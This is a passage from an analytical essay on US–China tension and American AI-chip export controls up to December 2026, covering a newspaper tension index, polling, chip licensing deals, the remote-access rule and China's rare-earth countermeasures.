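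The index jumps in 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, during the standoff over an American spy plane on Hainan Island. It rises in 2008 with unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang, in December 2018 with the arrest of a Huawei executive, and in 2019 with the tariff war. It peaks in March 2020, when the administration was blaming China for the pandemic, and spikes again in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. Since 2015 the index has stayed above its long-run average. An earlier version by Rogers, Sun and Webster (2021), in *US–China Tensions*, used ten newspapers and also peaked in March 2020. They noted that its content had shifted over time from geopolitical conflicts towards economic ones.

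A count of newspaper articles might reflect little more than journalists' habits, so Rogers, Sun and Sun compared it with four other records. A correlation of 1 means that two series move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

| Record | What the researchers counted | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls, 2008–2023 | Share of transcripts with a tension word within ten words of "China", "Chinese" or "Beijing" | 0.735 by quarter, 0.850 by year |
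| State of the Union addresses, 2000–2024 | China-related words as a share of all words | 0.72 |
| Bills in Congress | Share of all bills that the researchers judged to be anti-China | 0.62 since 2000, 0.82 since 2009 |
| United Nations votes, 1993–2022 | Share of votes on which the two countries differed | 0.70 |

The researchers found 2,067 bills that mentioned China or related places and scored each by hand as likely to raise tension, lower it or do neither. The share of anti-China bills rose sharply from the 2015–16 Congress onward, as did the index.

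These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the series rise over the period, and two rising series will correlate even if they are unrelated. The earnings-call measure also uses the same tension words as the newspaper index. The tests on other countries seem more convincing. Rogers and colleagues used the same method and newspapers to measure American tension with Japan, which declined, and with Canada, which showed no trend, so the method doesn't automatically produce a rise. Left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers also gave similar results. The upward trend remained when the researchers divided by the number of articles about China instead of by all articles.

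A rise of one standard deviation in the tension index was followed by a fall in American firms' investment in the next quarter equal to 13.9% of its average level. The effect appeared before the trade disputes of 2018 and came more through uncertainty about future restrictions than through restrictions already in place. In a recorded talk, Hoover Institution's *U.S.-China Tension* (2024), Bo Sun concluded that companies might cope fairly well with permanent high tension once they knew what to expect.

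It is harder to establish whether the tension is permanent. Yenilmez and Kantar (2026), in *Is It Virtual or Real?*, tested a US-China tension index for speculative bubbles and found none, even around 2008, 2020 and 2022. They conclude that the rises reflect lasting structural shocks, but the test can't show that the shocks are lasting. It looks for growth that feeds on itself, as when buyers bid up a price because it is already rising. A series without such growth can still fall back to its old level within a year or two.

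### What Americans think of China in 2026

The hardening in public opinion happened in steps. In Pew Research Center's telephone polls, 52% of Americans had a favourable view of China in 2011. Unfavourable views jumped from 40% to 51% between 2012 and 2013, and from 48% to 60% between 2018 and 2019. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, give the full series along with the newer results from Pew's regular survey panel:

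| | Favourable | Unfavourable | Call China an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 21% | 77% | 34% |
| Spring 2022 | 16% | 82% | 25% |
| Spring 2023 | 14% | 83% | 38% |
| Spring 2024 | 16% | 81% | 42% |
| Spring 2025 | 21% | 77% | 33% |
| 2026 (March; "enemy" in January) | 27% | 71% | 28% |

Joining the telephone and panel results into one line would exaggerate the decline. Pew used both methods in March 2020 and got 27% favourable by telephone but 19% from the panel. The same caution applies to the telephone figures for "enemy" that Pew Research Center (2026) gives for comparison, which were 15% in 2012 and 26% in 2020. Answers to the "enemy" question also vary a good deal over short periods. The panel figure in January 2022 was 35%, ten points higher than in that spring's survey.

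Even so, favourable views of China have nearly doubled since 2023, and the share who call China an enemy has dropped by about fifteen points in each party since 2024. In January 2026, 60% of respondents chose "competitor". Views differ by age as well as party. Among Republicans, 55% of those aged 50 or over called China an enemy, compared with 32% of those under 50.

Later polls also found Americans warming to China. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports a Chicago Council survey from July in which Americans rated their feelings towards China at 39 on average, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100. This was up from 26 in 2024, the lowest the Council has recorded. 57% preferred friendly cooperation and engagement, while 40% wanted to limit the growth of China's power. Among Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement, however,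 63% wanted to limit it. *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years* (Clancy, 2026) reports a September survey in which 1,168 people rated China on a similar scale. Their feelings were warmer than in 2021 but still cold overall.

In the most recent poll, which YouGov conducted on 20–23 November 2026, 28% of Americans considered China an enemy, 32% called it unfriendly, and only 21% called it friendly or an ally (*Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin*, 2026). A December 2026 Brookings Institution report found that Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed on avoiding war, though Democrats favoured cooperation and Republicans wanted to keep an American advantage, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*. Even American Compass (2026), which campaigns for tighter chip controls, found that 59% of the 1,000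 people it surveyed thought the opening of markets between the two countries had been mostly positive.

Public hostility peaked in 2023 or 2024, depending on the question, and has fallen since. This fits poorly with a simple version of the gradual view, in which hostility only accumulates. If Geyiktepe and Rodrik are right that the national tone spreads upwards from the public, politicians should eventually soften too. But that could take many years, and the voters who matter most to a Republican president have softened less than other voters.

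### How tone, policy and events come apart

Tone is what people say, policy is the rules a government makes, and events are things like a spy-plane collision or a pandemic. Zeng, Wells and colleagues (2022) explain why researchers often measure tone in *Bilateral Tensions, the Trade War, and US–China Trade Relations*. They argue that open clashes between the two countries have been rare, and that talk of rivalry and decoupling probably matters more to companies deciding where to trade. They measured tension using negative language in major American news media and found that it reduced US imports from China between 2002 and early 2018, before the tariffs. Tone therefore has effects of its own, but it is still a poor guide to when a government will act.

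Around 2000, for example, hostile language and bad events coincided with the largest opening of trade between the two countries in a generation. Congress was already negative about China, and the tension index jumped twice in two years. Yet Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001.

October 2022 shows the reverse. That month's rules were important, but the month is not among the peaks that Rogers and colleagues identify. Sun said in her talk that the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States a few months later did cause a spike. Most newspaper readers could follow the balloon story, but they would need some explanation of a presumption of denial for chips above a performance threshold. By November 2026, when BIS restricted remote access to chips, feelings towards China were warmer than they had been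 for years.

A steady change in attitudes can cause a sudden change in policy. Suppose hostility in Washington rises by one point a year, from 1 to 20, and officials impose broad controls once it passes 15. Policy would stay the same for fifteen years and then change abruptly in the sixteenth, even though attitudes changed no more that year than in any other. Governments have thresholds like this because a broad rule needs legal authority, a tested method and enough support to survive objections from industry. Congress provided the authority in 2018, and the Huawei case provided the method in 2020.

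So the falling tone of presidential language doesn't refute the claim that policy broke in October 2022, which has to be tested against the record of policy. The newspaper index also can't show whether hostile coverage pushes officials to act or just reports what they have done. When an audience member asked Sun about this, she said she thought influence ran in both directions, and that her team had so far looked only at which changes happened at the same time.

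### A worked test for a break

A simple way to estimate the probability of a lasting shift is to label each quarter in turn as tightening if it brought new restrictions on China, or quiet if it did not. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a quarter brings new restrictions with probability 0.6 if there has been a lasting shift and 0.3 if there has not. The two possibilities start out equally likely.

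A tightening quarter is twice as likely under a shift (0.6 against 0.3), so it doubles the odds. A quiet quarter has a probability of 0.4 under a shift and 0.7 otherwise, so it multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. After three tightening quarters and one quiet one, the odds are

2 × 2 × 2 × 0.57 ≈ 4.6 to 1,

which is a probability of 82%. Three more quiet quarters multiply the odds by 0.57 three times, bringing them down to about 0.85 to 1, or 46%. In less than a year the forecaster has gone from fairly confident to slightly doubtful, without any restriction having gone away.

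The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.3, which assumes that tightening was fairly unusual before the supposed shift. The strongest argument for the gradual view challenges that assumption. Someone who thinks Washington was hardening anyway might put the probability of tightening without a shift at 0.5. A quarter with tightening then multiplies the odds of a shift by only 1.2, and a quiet one multiplies them by 0.8. The same first four quarters raise the probability of a shift to just 58%, and the next three lower it to 41%. People who agree on every date in the record can therefore still disagree about whether there was a break, because they disagree about how common tightening was before it.

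The example gives every tightening quarter the same weight, so the rules of October 2022 count no more than adding a few companies to the Entity List. A better version would score each measure, perhaps by the value of the trade it affects or the number of firms it covers. The example also treats quarters as independent, although one decision often leads to several rules. The revision of October 2023 followed largely from the 2022 rules, so counting both as separate evidence would overstate the case for a shift.

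It also allows for only two possibilities. A fair test would include a third, the gradual view, in which the probability of new restrictions rises over many years, say from 0.2 to 0.6. The starting date can bias the result too. An analyst who starts the count in October 2022 because that month was so striking has already used the strongest evidence to choose the date, and shouldn't count it again as proof.

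The example also has no category for a quarter in which the government withdraws a restriction, as Trump did for ZTE in July 2018. This omission matters more after 2025 than it did before. Marking such a quarter as quiet would understate the evidence against a lasting shift, since a withdrawal is much stronger evidence than three months in which BIS published nothing.

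## The view that restrictions have become bargaining chips

Trump's rescue of ZTE in 2018 looked like an exception at the time. Since he returned to office in January 2025, his administration has lifted, suspended or loosened four technology controls on China, three of them during trade talks and two in return for a share of the seller's revenue. People who hold this view conclude that Washington now treats such controls as things to trade. They can accept that October 2022 was a break in policy, or that opinion hardened over decades, and still doubt that either helps predict which chips China will be able to buy next year.

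### The Diffusion Rule and the H20

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Days before that date, under the new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster, and BIS promised a replacement without settling what it would contain.

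This withdrawal gives the bargaining view little support. China offered nothing in return, and the main beneficiaries were buyers in third countries and American sellers. In the same week, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American law. The warning angered Beijing, which had just agreed with Washington in Geneva to cut tariffs.

The H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, is much better evidence. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, after talks in Geneva and London, the administration promised to grant the licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the restriction had been a "negotiating chip" in those talks, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to the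 deal on rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

Lutnick also argued that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This is hard to reconcile with his first reason. If selling the H20 served American interests, lifting the ban was no concession, and China traded for something Washington wanted to do anyway. If the ban protected national security, the administration gave up some security for magnets. The revenue share is even harder to explain on security grounds, since giving the government 15% of a sale doesn't make it safer.

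### The truce of autumn 2025

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule combined listed firms' stakes, so it covered a company if one listed firm held 30% of it and another held 25%. Two weeks earlier, BIS had added 23 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, according to PRIA's *U.S. Blacklists 32 Firms from China, India Over Security Fears*. On 9 October China announced broad new controls on rare earths and related technology.

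Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a one-year truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the American concessions, which included suspending the Affiliates Rule and some measures against Chinese shipping, both from 10 November. Lowenkron (2025) reported for Bloomberg that China would suspend its newest rare-earth controls and end investigations of American chip companies. Washington also cut a tariff linked to fentanyl. China said this lowered the average American tariff on its goods from 57% to 47%, according to Fortune (2025).

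A client note from the law firm Wiley, *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, says the US suspended the Affiliates Rule "in return for" China delaying its October controls. This is the clearest example of Washington using a technology control as leverage against Beijing. Each government withdrew a threat to the other's supply chains, which is quite different from trading a security measure for soybean purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) also only suspends the rule, so it would return unless BIS acted again. BIS probably did, since PRIA lists a later notice about extending a suspension.

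The truce's published terms did not ease US limits on high-bandwidth memory, although the Financial Times had reported in August that Chinese officials wanted this. Trump said after the meeting that China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips, but that this would not include Blackwell, the company's newest line.

### The H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the performance measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses, while the H20 scores about 2,400. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

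The Federal Register lists several conditions in the rule besides the cap on volume. Chinese orders must not delay deliveries to American customers or take up factory capacity those customers need. The buyer must screen its own customers, so that a banned organisation can't use the chips remotely. The chips also had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan. This let the government collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government probably required this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

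China's leaders made no visible concession in return for the US decision to allow H200 sales to China. The published Busan terms do not mention the chip, and Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The US government's payment came out of chip sales. The control was therefore negotiable, but the negotiation seems to have been largely between the White House and Nvidia.

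Sales started slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The halt was the company's decision, and three days later Bessent still described the H200 as the best chip that China could buy under licence.

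Bessent also spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, which is a strange description of $2.4 billion in three months. That rate comes to $9.6 billion a year, not far below the $12 billion of H20 sales that the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast for 2024. He may have been thinking of the year as a whole, or of the much larger sales Nvidia had hoped for.

| Restriction | Age when Washington gave way | What Washington did | What it got |
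|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the H20 | 3 months | Promised to approve them | Magnets, by officials' account, and 15% of revenue |
| Licences for chip-design software | About 5 weeks | Withdrew the requirement | Magnets |
| Affiliates Rule | 6 weeks | Suspended it for a year | A delay of China's October controls |
| Presumption of denial for the H200 | Over 2 years | Moved to case-by-case review | 25% of sales |

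In the three cases where China gave something in return, Trump's own administration had imposed the restriction only weeks or months earlier. Whatever its motives at the time, the administration created leverage and then used it. Only the H200 decision loosened a control inherited from Biden. A forecaster who had bet in January 2025 that Washington would trade away the core of the 2022 rules would have been right about one important class of chips and wrong about Blackwell, memory and chipmaking tools.

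### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Beijing they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). China promised to buy farm products and Boeing aircraft. The two governments also planned a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment, and agreed to discuss tariff cuts on at least $30 billion of products. Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi to Set Up Trade and Investment Boards, China Says* (2026) reported that Trump had not raised an extension of the truce. According to the accounts compared in NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), neither government would confirm an extension, though China said that one would benefit both countries.

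By then Trump had lost some of his tariff leverage because the Supreme Court had struck down a core part of his tariffs. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* suggests that the Beijing talks settled how the United States would restore those on China. With less freedom to raise tariffs, Trump might be expected to rely more on technology controls, as threats or concessions, but the United States made no new concession on chips in the months after the talks. On 31 May BIS reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licences for advanced chips, guidance that the law firm Greenberg Traurig reads as a limit on the non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule. In June the Pentagon designated more firms as "Chinese military companies", according to the Federal Register. That label mainly restricts defence contracts, but China resents it.

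The September summit produced the first AI commitments. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for all AI. The channel does not limit what either country may build, and the announcement did not relax any export controls.

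The commitment at Shenzhen went further, though its exact scope is uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports how Bessent described it on CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. A drone that chose its own target would break the first version but might be allowed under the two narrower ones. All three go beyond the agreement of November 2024, when Biden and Xi said that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

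Accounts of the economic talks also differ. CBS News reports that the White House said the Board of Trade began work in the week of the September summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry said the board first met on 13 November, by video. Ng writes that the leaders' earlier meetings had extended the truce to 10 January 2027. That moved the deadline by only two months, and Reuters expected the truce's future to depend on a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. With an extension that short, each side has a reason to keep its concessions temporary.

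### The restrictions of autumn 2026

The evidence against the bargaining view comes mostly from the same autumn as the friendliest meetings. On 8 September, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). The advisory restricts nothing, so it is weak evidence about policy, but it does show that agencies were willing to embarrass Beijing shortly before a summit.

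The 16 November rule on remote access is much stronger evidence. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule keeps much of that reasoning and controls the hardware instead.

Suppliers now need a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world provides more than 12 million units of computing power, as scored by BIS, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. That is enough to run a popular model or train a small one, but leading laboratories train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

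Morrison Foerster explains how BIS tried to close the obvious ways round this limit. Operators can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A later change of use can also require a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

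The second part of the rule applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files regular reports. All five countries would also have faced licensing under the Diffusion Rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions. BIS also tightened its checks on factories that make advanced chips for designers in the countries now subject to licensing.

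The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published this rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen this happen. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds call the episode "Bessent's Commerce coup" and the rule the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The week before, Bessent had complained publicly that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. But sixteen months earlier he had called the H20 ban a negotiating chip, so dividing the administration into fixed camps of hawks and dealmakers would be too simple.

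The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement had been. The company supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Commerce was already investigating it when it asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months later. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). All seven face a presumption of denial for export licences. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*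 (2026). In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

The delay is some of the best evidence for the bargaining view. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce held up the listing for months despite pressure from Bessent and others. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If so, the truce led officials to put off enforcing rules that formally remained in place. That effect doesn't appear in any list of the truce's terms or in a count of new and withdrawn rules.

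### Could Congress make controls harder to trade?

BIS can reverse its own regulations, so a control is hardest for a president to bargain away when Congress has written it into law. Congress's arms embargo has lasted since 1990, and its stricter satellite licensing of 1999 lasted more than a decade.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the new members take their seats in January. Several bills were already under discussion. The House has passed one by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would give the November rule a firmer legal basis, but a president could still decide how strictly to apply it. Senators have proposed tracking chips after sale and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking tools.

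Another proposal would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips going to China. The experience with weapons exports suggests this might not stop presidents from bargaining with the restrictions. Congress has had a similar power over major arms sales for decades and has never used it to block one outright. A resolution of disapproval needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

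The elections therefore matter less than the size of the victory suggests, since Democrats would need many Republican votes to bind Trump against his will. Some Republicans may provide them. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican, expected bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, senators of both parties pressed Huang about smuggling. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked "why our government let him do that", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

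Oversight is likely to have an effect sooner than legislation. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. An official who expects to explain a delayed listing under oath has a reason not to delay the next one. This would make it politically riskier to trade a control away, though it wouldn't stop a president who was willing to take the risk. A binding law is most likely to come as part of the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto, but Congress dropped the ZTE ban from that bill in 2018.

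### The five tests in December 2026

The evidence on the aim of policy now points in both directions. The limit that Biden's officials held at 4,800 suggested that they wanted to hold China back, but in January 2026 BIS opened the way to licences for chips scoring up to 21,000, more than four times as high. By then Nvidia was already selling Blackwell and preparing its successor, so the H200 was close to two generations old. This looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected. If Washington lets China buy Blackwell once it is equally old, policy will in practice have returned to that older aim. If the H200 is still the ceiling in 2028, the January decision will look more like a single concession. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said in late November that sales of the next generation would face more rigorous procedures, which leaves both possibilities open.

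BIS has broadened the controls by restricting rented computing power. But the suspension of the Affiliates Rule has narrowed them, because a listed company can again buy through a subsidiary that is not itself listed.

Most of Biden's policy has survived the change of president. Trump's officials kept the controls on the most advanced chips, the worldwide reach of the direct-product rule and the licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad. They dropped the Diffusion Rule but brought back licensing for five of the countries it would have covered. The main part of Biden's policy that has not survived is the presumption that export licence applications for chips of the H200's class would be denied.

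The policy does worst on resistance to bargaining, but it does not fail completely. Washington gave up recent restrictions readily and one older restriction at a price. It has not traded away its restrictions on Blackwell chips, and it issued the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi. Officials who saw every control as a bargaining chip would more likely have held the rule back and offered to cancel it in Shenzhen.

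China's first response to the November rule was a protest on 17 November, when its Commerce Ministry said it "firmly opposed" the measures. American officials had been preparing for something stronger, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China's rare-earth controls of 2025 had already shown that it could do much more than protest, and they explain a good part of Washington's willingness to bargain over restrictions.

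### Whether summits and restrictions form one policy

Friendly summits and strict controls are compatible in principle. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States signed arms agreements with the Soviet Union and sold it grain, while Washington and its allies kept their controls on strategic technology. Bessent describes relations with China similarly, telling CNBC that Washington does not want to separate the two economies and that "we just need to de-risk". On this account, tariffs, farm goods and crisis communications are open to negotiation but the best chips are not.

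The record since January 2025 is too inconsistent for that account to be the whole explanation. If the government had settled which technologies it was willing to bargain over, it would not have banned the H20 in April and licensed it in July, and it would not normally have had the Treasury write a Commerce rule. That rule and the Megaspeed listing came within three weeks of a lost election and during a scandal over smuggled chips, so domestic pressure probably explains their timing better than a long-term plan does.

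The White House has not turned against Nvidia either. Huang resigned in mid-November and was back in his post by early December. He told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. Rhodium Group expects a "muddled path", in which fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of advisers keep Washington from committing fully to either deals or enforcement. That seems the most accurate description of the past two years. Such a policy is hard to forecast because the next decision depends heavily on who has the president's attention that month.

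The November rule will soon test the bargaining view again. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, public comments on the rule close on 19 January, and existing data centres need their licences by 17 February. BIS could weaken the rule without withdrawing it, by approving most applications or raising the 12 million limit. If it does so within weeks of a new trade deal, that would support the bargaining view, as the Affiliates Rule does. If BIS keeps the limit and refuses licences to large Chinese users, that would count against the view, because Washington would have kept an expensive restriction through a negotiation in which China had strong reason to ask for its removal.

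## What China has done in return, and whether it is racing

Washington has been willing to bargain over its restrictions largely because China showed in 2025 that it could withhold materials that American manufacturers can't easily replace. In October 2026 China also proposed controls on exports of its own AI technology. These measures are good evidence on whether the hostility is mutual but much weaker evidence on whether China is trying to build the most advanced AI before the United States does, although people often treat the two questions as one.

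### The rare-earth controls of 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. The European Parliament's *China's rare-earth export restrictions* (2025) describes the export controls China imposed in April and October 2025 as responses to American tariffs, though China cited national security. The April controls required licences to export medium and heavy rare earths. The resulting magnet shortage helped China regain access to chip-design software and the H20 chip that summer.

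The October controls reached much further. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation of the main notice, foreign exporters would need Chinese approval to ship certain goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. The notice covered goods with magnet materials or sputtering targets, the blocks from which a machine deposits thin films on a chip. The threshold was 0.1% of value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. Ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium could therefore bring a $100 magnet made in Japan under Chinese jurisdiction.

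China had borrowed most of this from American law. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) identifies Chinese versions of the US rule on content, the foreign direct product rule, and the new rule on affiliates of listed companies. The Chinese controls were broader in one respect, because they covered a wide range of commercial goods regardless of any security use, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted. The Chinese commerce ministry defended the controls in *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls*, saying that rare earths have both civilian and military uses and that controlling such goods is normal international practice.

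The timing suggests retaliation. The trade scholar Cui, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, points out that the notices came ten days after Washington published its Affiliates Rule. But ten days is very little time to design a worldwide licensing system, so China probably had the system ready and chose when to announce it. A Chinese regulation of 2024 already contained early versions of the American content and direct-product rules, according to an article on Geopolitechs, a newsletter about Chinese technology policy, though it said only that the ministry "may" apply them.

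China's October controls worked as a threat before most of them took effect. Trump had announced a 100% tariff on Chinese goods for November, and Lowenkron reported that Trump dropped it as part of the deal at Busan. China suspended the controls on 7 November 2025, before the rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December. The suspension was to last a year, but Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, gives the new end date as 10 January 2027, the day the truce expires.

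China kept its older controls. The law firm Pillsbury called the suspension a "tactical de-escalation" that left a number of restrictions on critical minerals intact. According to JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items*, these included the April licensing requirement and a ban on sending dual-use goods to American military users. China can therefore still slow deliveries by delaying individual licences, without announcing anything.

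So the hostility is mutual, in that each government has built a means of hurting the other's industry and used it. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls lead China to look for more leverage, including around Taiwan. The events of 2025 fit the first half of that prediction, but the escalation stopped within a month, once each side had seen what the other could do.

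### Why China has held back from buying American chips

China's treatment of Nvidia is harder to explain as retaliation, because much of the harm falls on Chinese companies. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington promised to license the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In January 2026, just as BIS opened the way for H200 exports, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs agents not to let the chip in. Nvidia's sales to China picked up later in the year, so Beijing seems to have delayed the purchases rather than refused them outright.

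One explanation is that the government wanted to protect the market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. As Sheehan argued in 2022, Chinese factories and designers improve by having customers, and customers who can get Nvidia chips tend to prefer them. The government may also have had sincere security fears, since American senators were proposing to track chips after sale. Or it may have hoped that appearing indifferent would get it better chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell. All three explanations imply that officials were willing to let Chinese laboratories go without computing power for some months, which is surprising if their overriding aim was to reach the frontier first.

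When Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026, Chinese companies that had planned to run models on the H200 had to revise their plans. Analysts quoted by Tao in the Global Times expected a long halt to speed up the move to Chinese chips, and one said Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's processors could already run many existing models. The Global Times is a state newspaper with good reason to play down a shortage, but the analysts it quoted conceded that China still lacked the most advanced lithography machines and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last "for quite some time".

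### Self-reliance before the American controls

China wanted to do without American technology long before October 2022. In *Shooting the Suns*, published in The Ideas Letter, Nicholas Bequelin of Yale Law School traces the military side of that goal to three shocks. The 1991 Gulf War convinced Chinese commanders that they were decades behind. In 2001, the American spy plane that landed on Hainan showed how much the United States could learn from other countries' signals. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 revealed how widely it was doing so. China's responses included its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou.

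The civilian policy is nearly as old. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and a year later its "Made in China 2025" plan called for domestic firms to supply 70% of core components and materials by 2025. Both came before ZTE's near-collapse in 2018. A forecaster who attributes all of China's chip programme to American controls is therefore overestimating how much Washington could undo by lifting them.

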